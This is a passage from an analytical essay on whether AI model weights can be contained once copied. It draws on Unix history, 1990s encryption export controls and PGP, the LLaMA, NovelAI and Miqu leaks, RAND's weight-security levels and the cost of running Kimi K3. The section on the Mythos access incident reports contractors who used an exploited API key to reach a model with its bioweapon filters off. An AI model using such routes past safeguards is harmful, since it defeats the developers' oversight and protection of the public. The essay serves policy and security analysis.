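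The history of Unix supports the claim that once an outsider has a copy, more copies cost almost nothing. AT&T's failure to suppress Lions' commentary supports the claim that nobody can recall a file that has spread. Code that people wanted spread widely, but HP-UX suggests that software in less demand can become hard to find. OSnews reports that most HP-UX patches since 2009 are unavailable without an expensive support contract, and that the later installation discs can't be found. The claim that whoever holds a copy can use it was true of Linux on a home PC, and is true of small AI models but not of the largest. Legal limits on distribution failed to keep the Unix source code secret, but they kept computer makers paying until programmers had written a replacement. The claim that a copy does nothing until a person uses it remains untested, because nobody expected an operating system to act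 on its own.

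## Encryption software and US export controls, 1991 to 2000

Unlike AT&T, which had licences and lawsuits to protect Unix, the American government could use criminal law to limit the spread of encryption software. It still gave up most of the attempt in 2000. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Muffett used the failure of these export controls as one of three precedents for the future of model weights. But the controls kept strong encryption out of most people's software for years, and cheap copying was only one reason they eventually failed.

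### Why encryption counted as a munition

For decades after the Second World War, armies and governments were almost the only customers for encryption. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) explain that the United States therefore classed all encryption as a munition, whatever its purpose. The State Department ran the export controls on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and wanted to remain able to read them.

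A company exporting a munition needed a licence that named the product and the customer, and getting one could take weeks or months. This process suited makers of military radios better than software companies, which sold through resellers and often didn't know who the final customers were. The law also required officials to refuse an export they thought militarily unwise, even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere.

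By the 1990s the US government could still control encryption products, but it had already lost control of the underlying mathematics. In the 1970s it published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an encryption method for general use. At about the same time, academics published the first work on public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without agreeing on a key beforehand. The NSA wanted legal power over such research but got only a voluntary scheme, in which researchers could send it their papers for comment. According to Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, the Justice Department had concluded by 1980 that applying the export rules to publications was unconstitutional.

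The US government controlled encryption exports mainly by limiting the length of keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper may have to try. In 1992 the NSA agreed to quickly approve certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Breaking a 56-bit key, the length used in DES, would have taken about 65,000 times as long.

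Americans could use whatever encryption they liked at home, but officials treated posting a program on the internet as exporting it, because foreigners could download it. They did not apply the same rule to printed code. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how the engineer Phil Karn asked in 1994 whether he could send abroad the textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a disk holding the code printed in it. The State Department replied that the book could go anywhere but the disk was subject to arms controls.

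### PGP

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let anyone encrypt email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Jarvis and Martin report in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that he hurried to finish it because of a Senate proposal that the government should be able to recover the plain text of encrypted messages. Zimmermann recalls in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021) that he sent the program to a couple of friends and that it was uploaded to the internet the next day, 6 June 1991.

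PGP soon spread around the world. In September 1992, Zimmermann and volunteer engineers released a second version in ten foreign languages, with much better cryptography. Zimmermann said at the time he meant to share PGP only with other Americans. He later admitted he had wanted it to reach people who needed protection from their own governments, but couldn't say so while prosecutors were trying to prove intent.

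The customs service opened a formal investigation in 1993. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface designed for scanners, so that readers abroad could scan the pages and recreate the working program. The government didn't challenge the book. Prosecutors closed the case in early 1996 without giving a reason, but Diffie and Landau suspect that the book contributed to the decision. It would have been awkward to prosecute Zimmermann for putting PGP online when a university press was openly selling the source code.

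The NSA seems to have worried about people learning from PGP as well as copying it. Robert Morris Sr., who had worked there, told Zimmermann in 2004 that the agency had been particularly afraid that PGP's source code would teach many people to write strong encryption software themselves.

### Clipper and the retreat

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called key escrow. Manufacturers would put a government-designed chip, Clipper, into telephones. The chip would encrypt calls with an 80-bit key, and two government agencies would each store half of every chip's key. Police with a court order could obtain both halves and listen to the calls.

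Security researchers objected that a store of everyone's keys would be an obvious target for hackers, and that nobody outside the government could check Clipper's secret algorithm. Few people wanted the chip, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users keep its encryption while blocking the government's access.

From 1997 the administration let companies export 56-bit DES products if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. But by then customers wanted 128-bit keys, which cost no more to use than weak ones, and the government dropped the condition for 56-bit products in September 1998. Jarvis and Martin argue that key escrow failed mainly because industry persuaded the government that it would damage American technology companies' growth abroad. They base this partly on interviews with people involved in the policy. Only about a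 fifth of the 55 people they approached agreed to take part, and some of those who did may have been protecting their reputations, but the explanation fits the government's subsequent retreat.

In 1999 a bill to relax the export rules passed five committees of the House of Representatives. In September, before the House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes itself. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, companies could export most retail products with keys of any length after a single government review. People could post open-source encryption code online if they notified the government. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) shows that the government still wanted to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern", so it kept part of the system.

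### Bernstein and Junger

The slogan "code is speech" came from two court cases in this period. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint. He wrote Snuffle, a program of fewer than four printed pages, to show how easily someone could turn a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department said he needed a licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995.

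In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit appeals panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected to the licensing system because it gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no appeal to a court. The majority expressly left open whether the First Amendment's protection of speech covers object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government issued the new export rules first, and the rehearing never took place.

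Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but said that national security could outweigh that protection. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new export rules.

Neither case left a binding decision striking down the controls. *Junger* came too late to have caused their relaxation, but *Bernstein* may have contributed to it. Diffie and Landau think the government was relieved to avoid a Supreme Court ruling that might have ended its control over cryptographic source code.

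### What the controls achieved

Diffie and Landau opposed the export controls but judged that the controls had prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty of the fifty years they were in force. Even in the 1990s, when anyone determined enough could get the encryption program PGP, most people used whatever encryption came with their software. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus had to remove encryption from the versions they sold abroad or replace it with a weaker "export-grade" form. Many companies couldn't afford to maintain two versions, so their American customers got the weaker version too.

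The government wanted this effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the administration had no power to limit encryption inside the United States, so it tried to influence the domestic market through export rules. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* still called export controls the most powerful obstacle to the spread of encryption. GILC, a civil-liberties campaign, had an interest in stressing the harm, but the large companies' weaker products support its view.

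The NSA benefited from export controls even though PGP was freely available. Its interception equipment had a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. When few people encrypted their messages, encryption itself marked a message as interesting. If everyone had used even weak encryption, the agency would have had far more trouble choosing what to keep. It therefore benefited when most people didn't encrypt, even if some did. Each year of delay in the spread of encryption helped the agency, just as a twelve-week delay in piracy helps a game publisher that uses Denuvo.

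The government changed its export rules in 2000, but it couldn't remove the weak encryption code already on people's computers. Many websites and browsers went on supporting export-grade keys so that they could communicate with old software. In 2015 security researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited this. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could make them use export-grade public keys of 512 bits, even though both also supported strong ones. (Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary keys to be equally secure.) The attacker could then break the weak key and read the traffic.

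### Whether the same causes apply to weights

In 2026, the United States also applied export controls to AI models, in an order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. How well the 1990s case predicts the results of such controls depends on which causes of the earlier failure remain.

The design of the encryption standard DES was published, so foreign programmers could write software that did exactly the same thing without smuggling a copy out of the United States. Published AI research helps well-funded rivals train substitute models, but nobody can reconstruct the original weights from it.

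The encryption programs Snuffle and PGP were short enough to print, Snuffle on a few sheets of paper and PGP in a book. At 1,500 weights to a page, DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model would take about 450 million pages, so the exemption for print would not help anyone trying to export it. But the model's size is little obstacle to sending the weights over the internet.

By 1999 American encryption companies had many foreign competitors. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products eighteen months earlier. At least 167 of the 805 used strong algorithms, and the foreign products were on average about as good as American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey, but an appendix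 listed the products so readers could check them.

Other governments had helped create this competition. In 1991, the Western countries that coordinated their export controls agreed to lift them for mass-market encryption software, according to *Crypto Law Survey* (Koops, 2005). Most followed the agreement, but the United States kept its own rules.

AI also has foreign suppliers, notably the Chinese developers of open-weight models, but far fewer companies can afford to train such a model than could write an encryption program. An export control can still keep a capability from foreigners as long as no foreign model matches the controlled one. The control loses most of its purpose once a foreign company releases a comparable model, even if the American model never leaks.

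PGP ran on the computers people already had. Small AI models do too, but the largest don't, so a government could lose control of a large model's file and still have some influence over who can run it.

**Commercial demand.** A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and by the late 1990s many business customers refused to buy software without strong encryption. Brokat, a German company, won half the European market for internet banking software after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American companies stood to lose much more than encryption sales. A 1998 study projected that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The range was very wide, but the forecast gave Congress a reason to act.

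Commercial pressure against export controls would be weaker for model weights than it was for encryption software. Netscape had to send its browser to foreign customers, but the developer of a closed model can sell the model's outputs abroad while keeping the weights at home. Such a company might not object to a ban on exporting weights, and might even welcome one that restrained competitors who give theirs away. A ban on serving foreign customers would hurt it much as the encryption rules hurt Netscape, and would probably meet similar opposition.

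### Would courts treat weights as speech?

The remaining cause, free-speech law, probably helps distributors of weights less than it helped Bernstein. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on people writing and reading Snuffle, whereas weights are closer to object code, on which the judges gave no opinion. Mark and Scher conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Trevino and Nikolich agree in *Securing the Weights* (2026), arguing that sharing weights is conduct because people don't use them to communicate.

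A recent ruling on files for 3D-printed guns supports the same conclusion. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, challenged a New Jersey law restricting them. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code. Whether it covers other code depends on what kind of code it is, who is sharing it with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. The court didn't decide whether the First Amendment covers the gun files, because the company hadn't explained what they expressed.

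Under this test, a developer who posts weights so that the public can run a model would have a weak case, and a researcher who sends them to colleagues who study how models work would have a better one. In 2001 a different appeals court had treated even object code as speech when programmers used it to inform one another, but it still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. A restriction on weights might therefore survive even if a court accepts that they are speech.

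The law on when code is protected as speech isn't settled. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something must also be expressive in some further way to qualify. The Court told New Jersey in September to respond, but it may still decline to hear the case (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

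Some lawyers also think the First Amendment gives AI broad protection. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that laws aimed at language models should face the most demanding test courts apply. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects what models produce and developers' choices about training data and guardrails. This argument is stronger against a law that dictates what a model may say than against one that limits who may receive its weights. Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, but points out that most people use models without having the weights.

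Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models could survive a First Amendment challenge even if courts treated weights as speech. Clear criteria, short deadlines and a right to appeal to a court would answer most of the Ninth Circuit's objections to the encryption rules.

PGP is good evidence that once an outsider has a copy, more copies cost almost nothing, and that nobody can recall a file that has spread. The persistence of export-grade code also supports the point about recall. PGP only partly supports the claim that a wanted file spreads widely, because it reached people who went looking for it, while most others kept the weak encryption that came with their software. Anyone with a copy could use it, but only because it ran on an ordinary computer. Legal limits on distribution failed against Zimmermann and his volunteers almost at once, but they restrained large software companies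 until 2000. PGP doesn't test the claim that a copy does nothing until a person uses it, since it encrypted only what its users told it to.

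## Leaked weights: LLaMA in 2023 and closed models since

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. Unlike Phil Zimmermann, who wanted PGP to reach people who needed it, Meta wanted to limit LLaMA to researchers it had approved, but it lost control of the models in about a week. RAND treats this as the only certain case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. However, Meta had been giving copies to researchers, whereas the developer of a closed model tries to keep every copy on a few guarded systems.

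### How LLaMA got out

Meta sent LLaMA's weights to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Vincent (2023), in *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, reported that some people feared misuse while others thought wider access would make AI safer. Somebody also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, to mock the application process, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. People could also get the files without the torrent. The developer shawwn told The Verge that one copy had come from Facebook itself, not from 4chan.

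Meta asked websites to take copies down, and GitHub removed shawwn's script for downloading the weights. Neither step stopped the people already sharing the torrent. In June, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal complained to Mark Zuckerberg that LLaMA was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, Senator Hawley's office, 2023). They thought Meta's vetting had been minimal. Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but any one of the many recipients could have posted the file.

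At first the files were hard to use. On 4 March one user reported loading the smallest model in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*, and only the most expensive gaming cards had that much. Six days later the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that ran the same model on a MacBook. It stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the file from about 14 gigabytes to about 4 and made the answers only slightly worse. Within days somebody ran the model on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, at about ten seconds per token. Stored this way, the largest LLaMA model still needed about 40 gigabytes of memory, more than most home computers had.

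Universities and companies were more careful than hobbyists. A company that built a product on the leaked weights risked a lawsuit. The academics who built Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users had to get LLaMA separately. Other groups trained free substitutes from scratch, much as Berkeley's volunteers had rewritten AT&T's utilities.

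That changed in July 2023, when Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and let most companies use it commercially. Meta had already given away some smaller language models in 2022, so it might have released Llama 2 this way without the leak.

### NovelAI and Miqu

In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and anime pictures, and stole the image model it had launched days earlier. The files were soon on a torrent. The model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so people had software that could run it. Hobbyists later merged the stolen weights into their own models.

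In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Users noticed that it answered like the best model from the French company Mistral, which customers could use only over a network. Within days Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that Miqu was an older Mistral model, built on Llama 2, and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He didn't demand its removal, but suggested on the model's page that the uploader might credit Mistral. RAND counts this, with some hesitation, as a second irreversible leak of a leading model.

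LLaMA and Miqu both leaked after their developers had given outsiders the files, which is also how songs leaked. Of these three model leaks, only NovelAI's began with a break-in at a company that was keeping its model to itself. Biddle and colleagues left secrets of this kind out of their darknet prediction.

### Who might steal a closed model

Developers of closed models keep the weights in far fewer places than Meta kept LLaMA's. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops. The speaker expected developers to increasingly keep weights only in data centres.

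Weights are easier to protect than a model's architecture, partly because of their size and partly because, as RAND points out, most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. They can use it through a restricted program that accepts inputs and returns answers without revealing the weights. In a later report, RAND contrasts weights with design know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. But a developer can't keep the weights entirely offline, because internet-connected computers need them to answer customers.

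For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry. It listed 38 attack methods, ranging from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and found real examples of most of them. It also defined five security levels, based on which attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
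|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, with monitoring of every copy |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through restricted programs; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; four layers |
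| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for serving customers; eight layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed on the first two levels but not on the last two. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone. Others thought no system could ever do much to hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority.

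### What developers say about their defences

Anthropic has published a fair amount about how it protects its weights. *Activating ASL3 protections*, released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes more than 100 security controls. For example, two people have to authorise access to the weights, and only approved programs can run on certain machines. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, not RAND's level 3, though both are meant to protect against similar attackers.

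Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights file is very large, so a thief who has broken in still has to send out a great deal of data. The model's ordinary answers are mostly text, which is small, so a long, heavy flow of data looks suspicious and security systems can block it. Cutting a connection from one gigabit to one megabit per second, for example, would increase the time needed to send a 671-gigabyte model from an hour and a half to about two months. Anthropic called its first version of these limits preliminary. It hopes eventually to make them so low that even a thief who had taken over much of the rest of its systems would have great difficulty getting the weights out before anyone noticed.

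Slowing down the connection could not have protected a three-minute song, but it might help protect model weights, which are much larger files. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so a developer still needs guards and searches.

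The May 2025 defences were meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and states using broad, untargeted methods, but not sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state, according to the policy quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 policy goes further on insiders, recommending that the industry guard against everyone up to the chief executive, and that it names RAND's level 4.

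*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, which would leave them exposed to a capable state. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had tested prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The roadmap also set a July 2027 target for many other improvements, including the physical security of data centres. Anthropic still doesn't promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

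### Has anyone already done it?

Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. NovelAI looks like an exception, but it was a small company with a modified version of a public model. No confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights seems to have become public between then and early December 2026.

This silence is weak evidence that no secret thefts have occurred. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. State intruders often stay inside a system for years before anyone finds them. A state that had copied a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not know about it. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed rules for large developers under which the theft of a model's weights would count as a "critical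 safety incident" (Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*). A duty to report such incidents would make silence somewhat more reassuring, but it would not reveal thefts that developers hadn't noticed.

The lack of public reports is much better evidence that no leading closed model has spread widely, as LLaMA did, than that none has been stolen. People recognised Miqu from its answers within days, although the uploader hadn't named Mistral. If thousands of people were running a stolen copy of a leading Claude or GPT model, somebody would almost certainly have noticed. A few secret thefts could easily have gone unreported.

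### The Mythos access incident

In April 2026 a small group of outsiders began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws (Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 in Firefox), and Anthropic had restricted it to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that the group met in a private Discord chat and that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. They reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks.

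The headline's "leaked" is misleading, because the group never had the model's weights. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report seems to describe the same incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic shut the contractors out within 90 minutes of learning about the incident.

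A developer can cut off someone who uses its model through an API, because every answer comes from the developer's computers. Meta couldn't do this with LLaMA once the weights had leaked, because anyone with a copy could keep using it for as long as they had a machine to run it on.

Temporary access can still cause lasting harm. Someone who uses the model to find a security flaw still knows about the flaw after losing access. Large numbers of the model's answers can also help train another model. American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

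David Lindner, security chief at a software company, told Fortune that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. That may be right, but it's speculation about access. Guessing a web address and borrowing a contractor's key are much easier than getting a very large file past the controls on outgoing data, so we can't infer much from the incident about whether anyone has the weights.

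### Would one theft be enough?

"Break once, break everywhere" applies only partly to closed models. It is roughly true that a developer has to stop every thief, but whether a single theft puts the model on torrent sites depends on who the thief is and what they want.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival country could steal weights and erase years of technological advantage, or that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. A state that steals weights mainly for the advantage would have good reason not to publish them, because publishing would give them to all its other rivals and alert the developer to the break-in. A criminal group might also prefer to keep its copy private and sell access or demand a ransom, since nobody pays much for a file that is free elsewhere. An angry employee or an activist is more likely to publish at once.

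States don't always keep their tools secret, though. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the NSA. Other attackers built one of them into WannaCry, ransomware that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries by RAND's count. A stolen model could leak from the state that took it in the same way, and the original developer couldn't control how carefully that state guarded it. To use the model widely, the state would also have to put it on more machines and give more people access. A stolen model is therefore likely to stay secret at first but may leak later.

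Even a published file might spread less freely than LLaMA did. The American telecommunications agency NTIA notes that large, heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects whether takedown requests work. A hobbyist could use a 4-gigabyte copy of LLaMA without anyone's permission, but a company that rents hundreds of gigabytes of specialised memory depends on a provider that lawyers can contact.

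The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are good evidence that once an outsider has one copy, more copies cost almost nothing, and that nobody can recall a file that has spread. LLaMA also shows how quickly a file can spread when people want it, but a state that stole weights secretly might not spread them. Whether someone with a copy of LLaMA could use it depended on the size of the model and, for the first week, on software that nobody had written yet. Legal limits made universities and companies cautious but didn't stop individuals from sharing it. The leaks don't test the claim that a copy does nothing until a person uses it, because LLaMA produced text only when somebody ran it.

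## Kimi K3: the cost of copying a model and the cost of running it

LLaMA leaked in early March 2023, and within about a week hobbyists had its smallest version running on a MacBook. They can't do that with Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026 and put online for anyone to download on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 43 times as many as the largest LLaMA model. A copy costs almost nothing, but a machine that runs it at a useful speed rents for about $70 an hour. (Moonshot released a successor, K3.1, in October.)

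### What is in the file

Developers often call a model's weights its parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the official description of the model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion "activated". The counts differ because K3 uses a design called mixture-of-experts. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks 16 of them for each token, leaving the other 880 unused. Every token also passes through parts that all tokens share, such as the attention layers, which relate a token to the ones before it.

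Moonshot shrank the file by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest value those bits can express. Developers have usually trained models with 16 or 32 bits per weight. The weights in K3's experts use 4 bits, which allow only 16 values, but each group of 32 weights also shares a scale, a number that multiplies those values to fit the group. Moonshot applied the rounding during the later stages of training, so the model could adjust to it, whereas the hobbyists who quantized LLaMA did so after Meta had finished training it.

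At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes (TB). The actual file is 1.56 TB. Runpod, a company that rents out AI hardware, explains that only the experts' weights use 4 bits, most of the other weights use 16, and the scales also take up space.

### Downloading it

The file is 1,561 gigabytes (GB), or about 12,500 gigabits, so downloading it takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. It takes about a day and a half on a home connection a tenth as fast.

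Downloading the model to a data centre is faster. Runpod tells customers to expect it to take 20 to 60 minutes and doesn't charge for incoming data. Customers do pay $24 to $72 to rent the chips while the file downloads, and about $100 a month to store it. These are small sums for a model that competes with the best closed ones. Someone who only wants to keep a copy can put it on a two-terabyte disk.

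### Fitting it into memory

To run the model, a computer has to load all 2.8 trillion weights into memory that its processors can read quickly. Only 104 billion are active for each token, but the router can pick any 16 experts for the next token, and its choice isn't known in advance. Featherless, a company that hosts open models, therefore describes K3 as needing the computation of a 104-billion-weight model and the memory of a 2.8-trillion-weight one.

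K3 takes up 1,561 GB, and the largest gaming graphics cards have 32 GB of memory, so K3 needs accelerators, the specialised chips in AI data centres. The table compares K3's size with the memory of groups of Nvidia accelerators, from the older H100 to the newer B300.

| Chips | Total memory | Room for all of K3? | Approximate rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100 | 640 GB | No | |
| 8 B200 | 1,536 GB | No, 25 GB short | |
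| 16 H200 | 2,256 GB | Yes | $69 |
| 8 B300 | 2,304 GB | Yes | $72 |
| 32 H100 | 2,560 GB | Yes | $64 |

The published guides are consistent with this arithmetic. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models on servers, recommends eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips as the easiest set-up, and says the model can "barely fit" on the eight B300s. The guide puts the minimum for B200s at 16. According to Northflank (2026), Moonshot hasn't published a minimum but recommends 64 or more accelerators. Hyperstack, another company that rents out hardware, explains that K3 runs more efficiently on a large group of chips with very fast connections between them.

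K3 can run on hardware that isn't on the official lists. Hyperstack got it running on 32 H100s, a setup vLLM didn't list. Eleven minutes after the software started, K3 answered questions, used tools and read images.

People can also quantize the model further. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* lists versions of 861 GB and 594 GB. Unsloth, which makes software for running and adapting open models, checked how often each version's most likely next token matched the original's. The 861 GB version matched about 90% of the time and the 594 GB version about 79%. A different token isn't necessarily a worse one, but Featherless thinks the smaller version has lost so much that K3's published test scores no longer describe it. Featherless sells access to the full model, so it has a reason to discourage people from running their own. The 594 GB version runs on four B200s at 36 tokens per second, according to Unsloth's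 *Kimi-K3-GGUF*. That is a big saving, but even this version is about 18 times too large for the memory of the best gaming card.

### How fast it can go

Ordinary computer memory is cheaper than accelerators, and a server can hold 1.6 TB of it, but running the model from it is slow. To produce one token, the processor has to read every active weight from memory, so the number of tokens per second can't exceed the memory's bandwidth (the amount of data it can deliver each second) divided by the bytes read per token.

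Featherless assumes that all 104 billion active weights take half a byte each, so a server must read 52 GB from memory for each token. A server with a memory bandwidth of 576 GB per second could then produce at most 11 tokens per second.

This estimate is probably too high, because much of what the processor reads for each token uses 16 bits per weight. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists the dimensions of the model's layers, which imply that the 16 experts chosen in each layer total about 49 billion weights across all layers. With their scales, these take up 26 GB. The remaining 55 billion active weights, at two bytes each, take up about 111 GB. The processor must therefore read about 137 GB per token, which limits the server to about four tokens per second. The same method gives a total file size of 1,557 GB, within 4 GB of the real one, so the split is unlikely to be far off.

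Someone could raise the limit by keeping the 111 GB of shared weights on graphics cards and only the experts in ordinary memory. The server would then read 26 GB per token from ordinary memory, which would limit it to about 22 tokens per second. But this setup needs four of the largest gaming cards as well as the server, and real speeds would be well below the limit.

Accelerators have much faster memory. vLLM measured 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 GB300s, which belong to the same generation as the B300. The speed rose to 370 tokens per second when a small extra model predicted the next few tokens and K3 checked them all at once.

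They can also serve many people together, because the chips can read a weight once and use it for several users' tokens. One user tried this on 16 H200s and posted the results in the discussion pages for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*. A single request ran at 16.8 tokens per second. With 54 requests at once, the machines produced 147 tokens per second in total, nearly nine times as many for the same rent, although each request got fewer than three. This is the main reason a company with many customers can offer K3 far more cheaply than a person can run it alone.

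### What three kinds of use cost

A plan posted in the discussion pages for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* proposed running the model at three to six tokens per second on a used server with 1.5 TB of memory, for between $6,000 and $9,000. The person who posted it hadn't built it. Others replied that the prices were fantasy, and one said that much new memory would cost about $50,000. Older second-hand memory would cost about $22,000 at the price another user gave. The plan also put all 111 GB of shared weights on two graphics cards that together hold only 64 GB. In a discussion of the model's system requirements, another user suggested 16 of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers, for a little over $100,000. So the hardware to run a private copy at a few tokens per second probably costs tens of thousands of dollars.

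This is a bad bargain for most people. At four tokens per second, a server produces about 350,000 tokens a day, which Moonshot sells for about $5. The buyers with the best reason to pay are those who want to keep their use private, such as hospitals or criminals. Even they could instead rent eight B300s for about $1,700 a day.

A company that wants K3 to answer its staff promptly can rent eight B300s from Runpod for $71.92 an hour, or about $52,500 a month, whether or not anyone uses the model. Featherless estimates that buying two servers with eight H200s each costs about $740,000, before electricity, cooling and an engineer to maintain them.

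Eight B300s have about 740 GB of memory left after loading the weights, and this has to hold the text of each user's conversation, among other things. Runpod's configuration handles 16 conversations at a time, each up to about 128,000 tokens long, although the model can in principle handle a million. Runpod describes the set-up as a platform for testing and small internal services. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, so the rented machine would have to produce about 1,300 tokens per second around the clock to be cheaper than paying Moonshot (ignoring what Moonshot charges for input).

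**Thousands of simultaneous agents.** vLLM's setup guide, *Kimi K3*, includes a configuration for 16 GB200 chips tested with up to 56 sessions at once. At that rate, 5,000 agents would need about 1,440 chips. If each chip rented for the same price as a B300 on Runpod, the total would be about $13,000 an hour, or more than $9 million a month. The true cost could be much lower, because a larger system would probably use its chips more efficiently and agents spend some of their time waiting for tools.

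Buying the tokens from a host doesn't change the scale of the cost. If each of the 5,000 agents wrote 30 tokens per second without stopping, the output alone would cost about $8,100 an hour, or nearly $6 million a month. That is affordable for governments and large companies but not for most hobbyists or small criminal groups. A customer who rents 1,440 of the newest accelerators is also much easier to notice than one who rents eight.

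### Hosting companies

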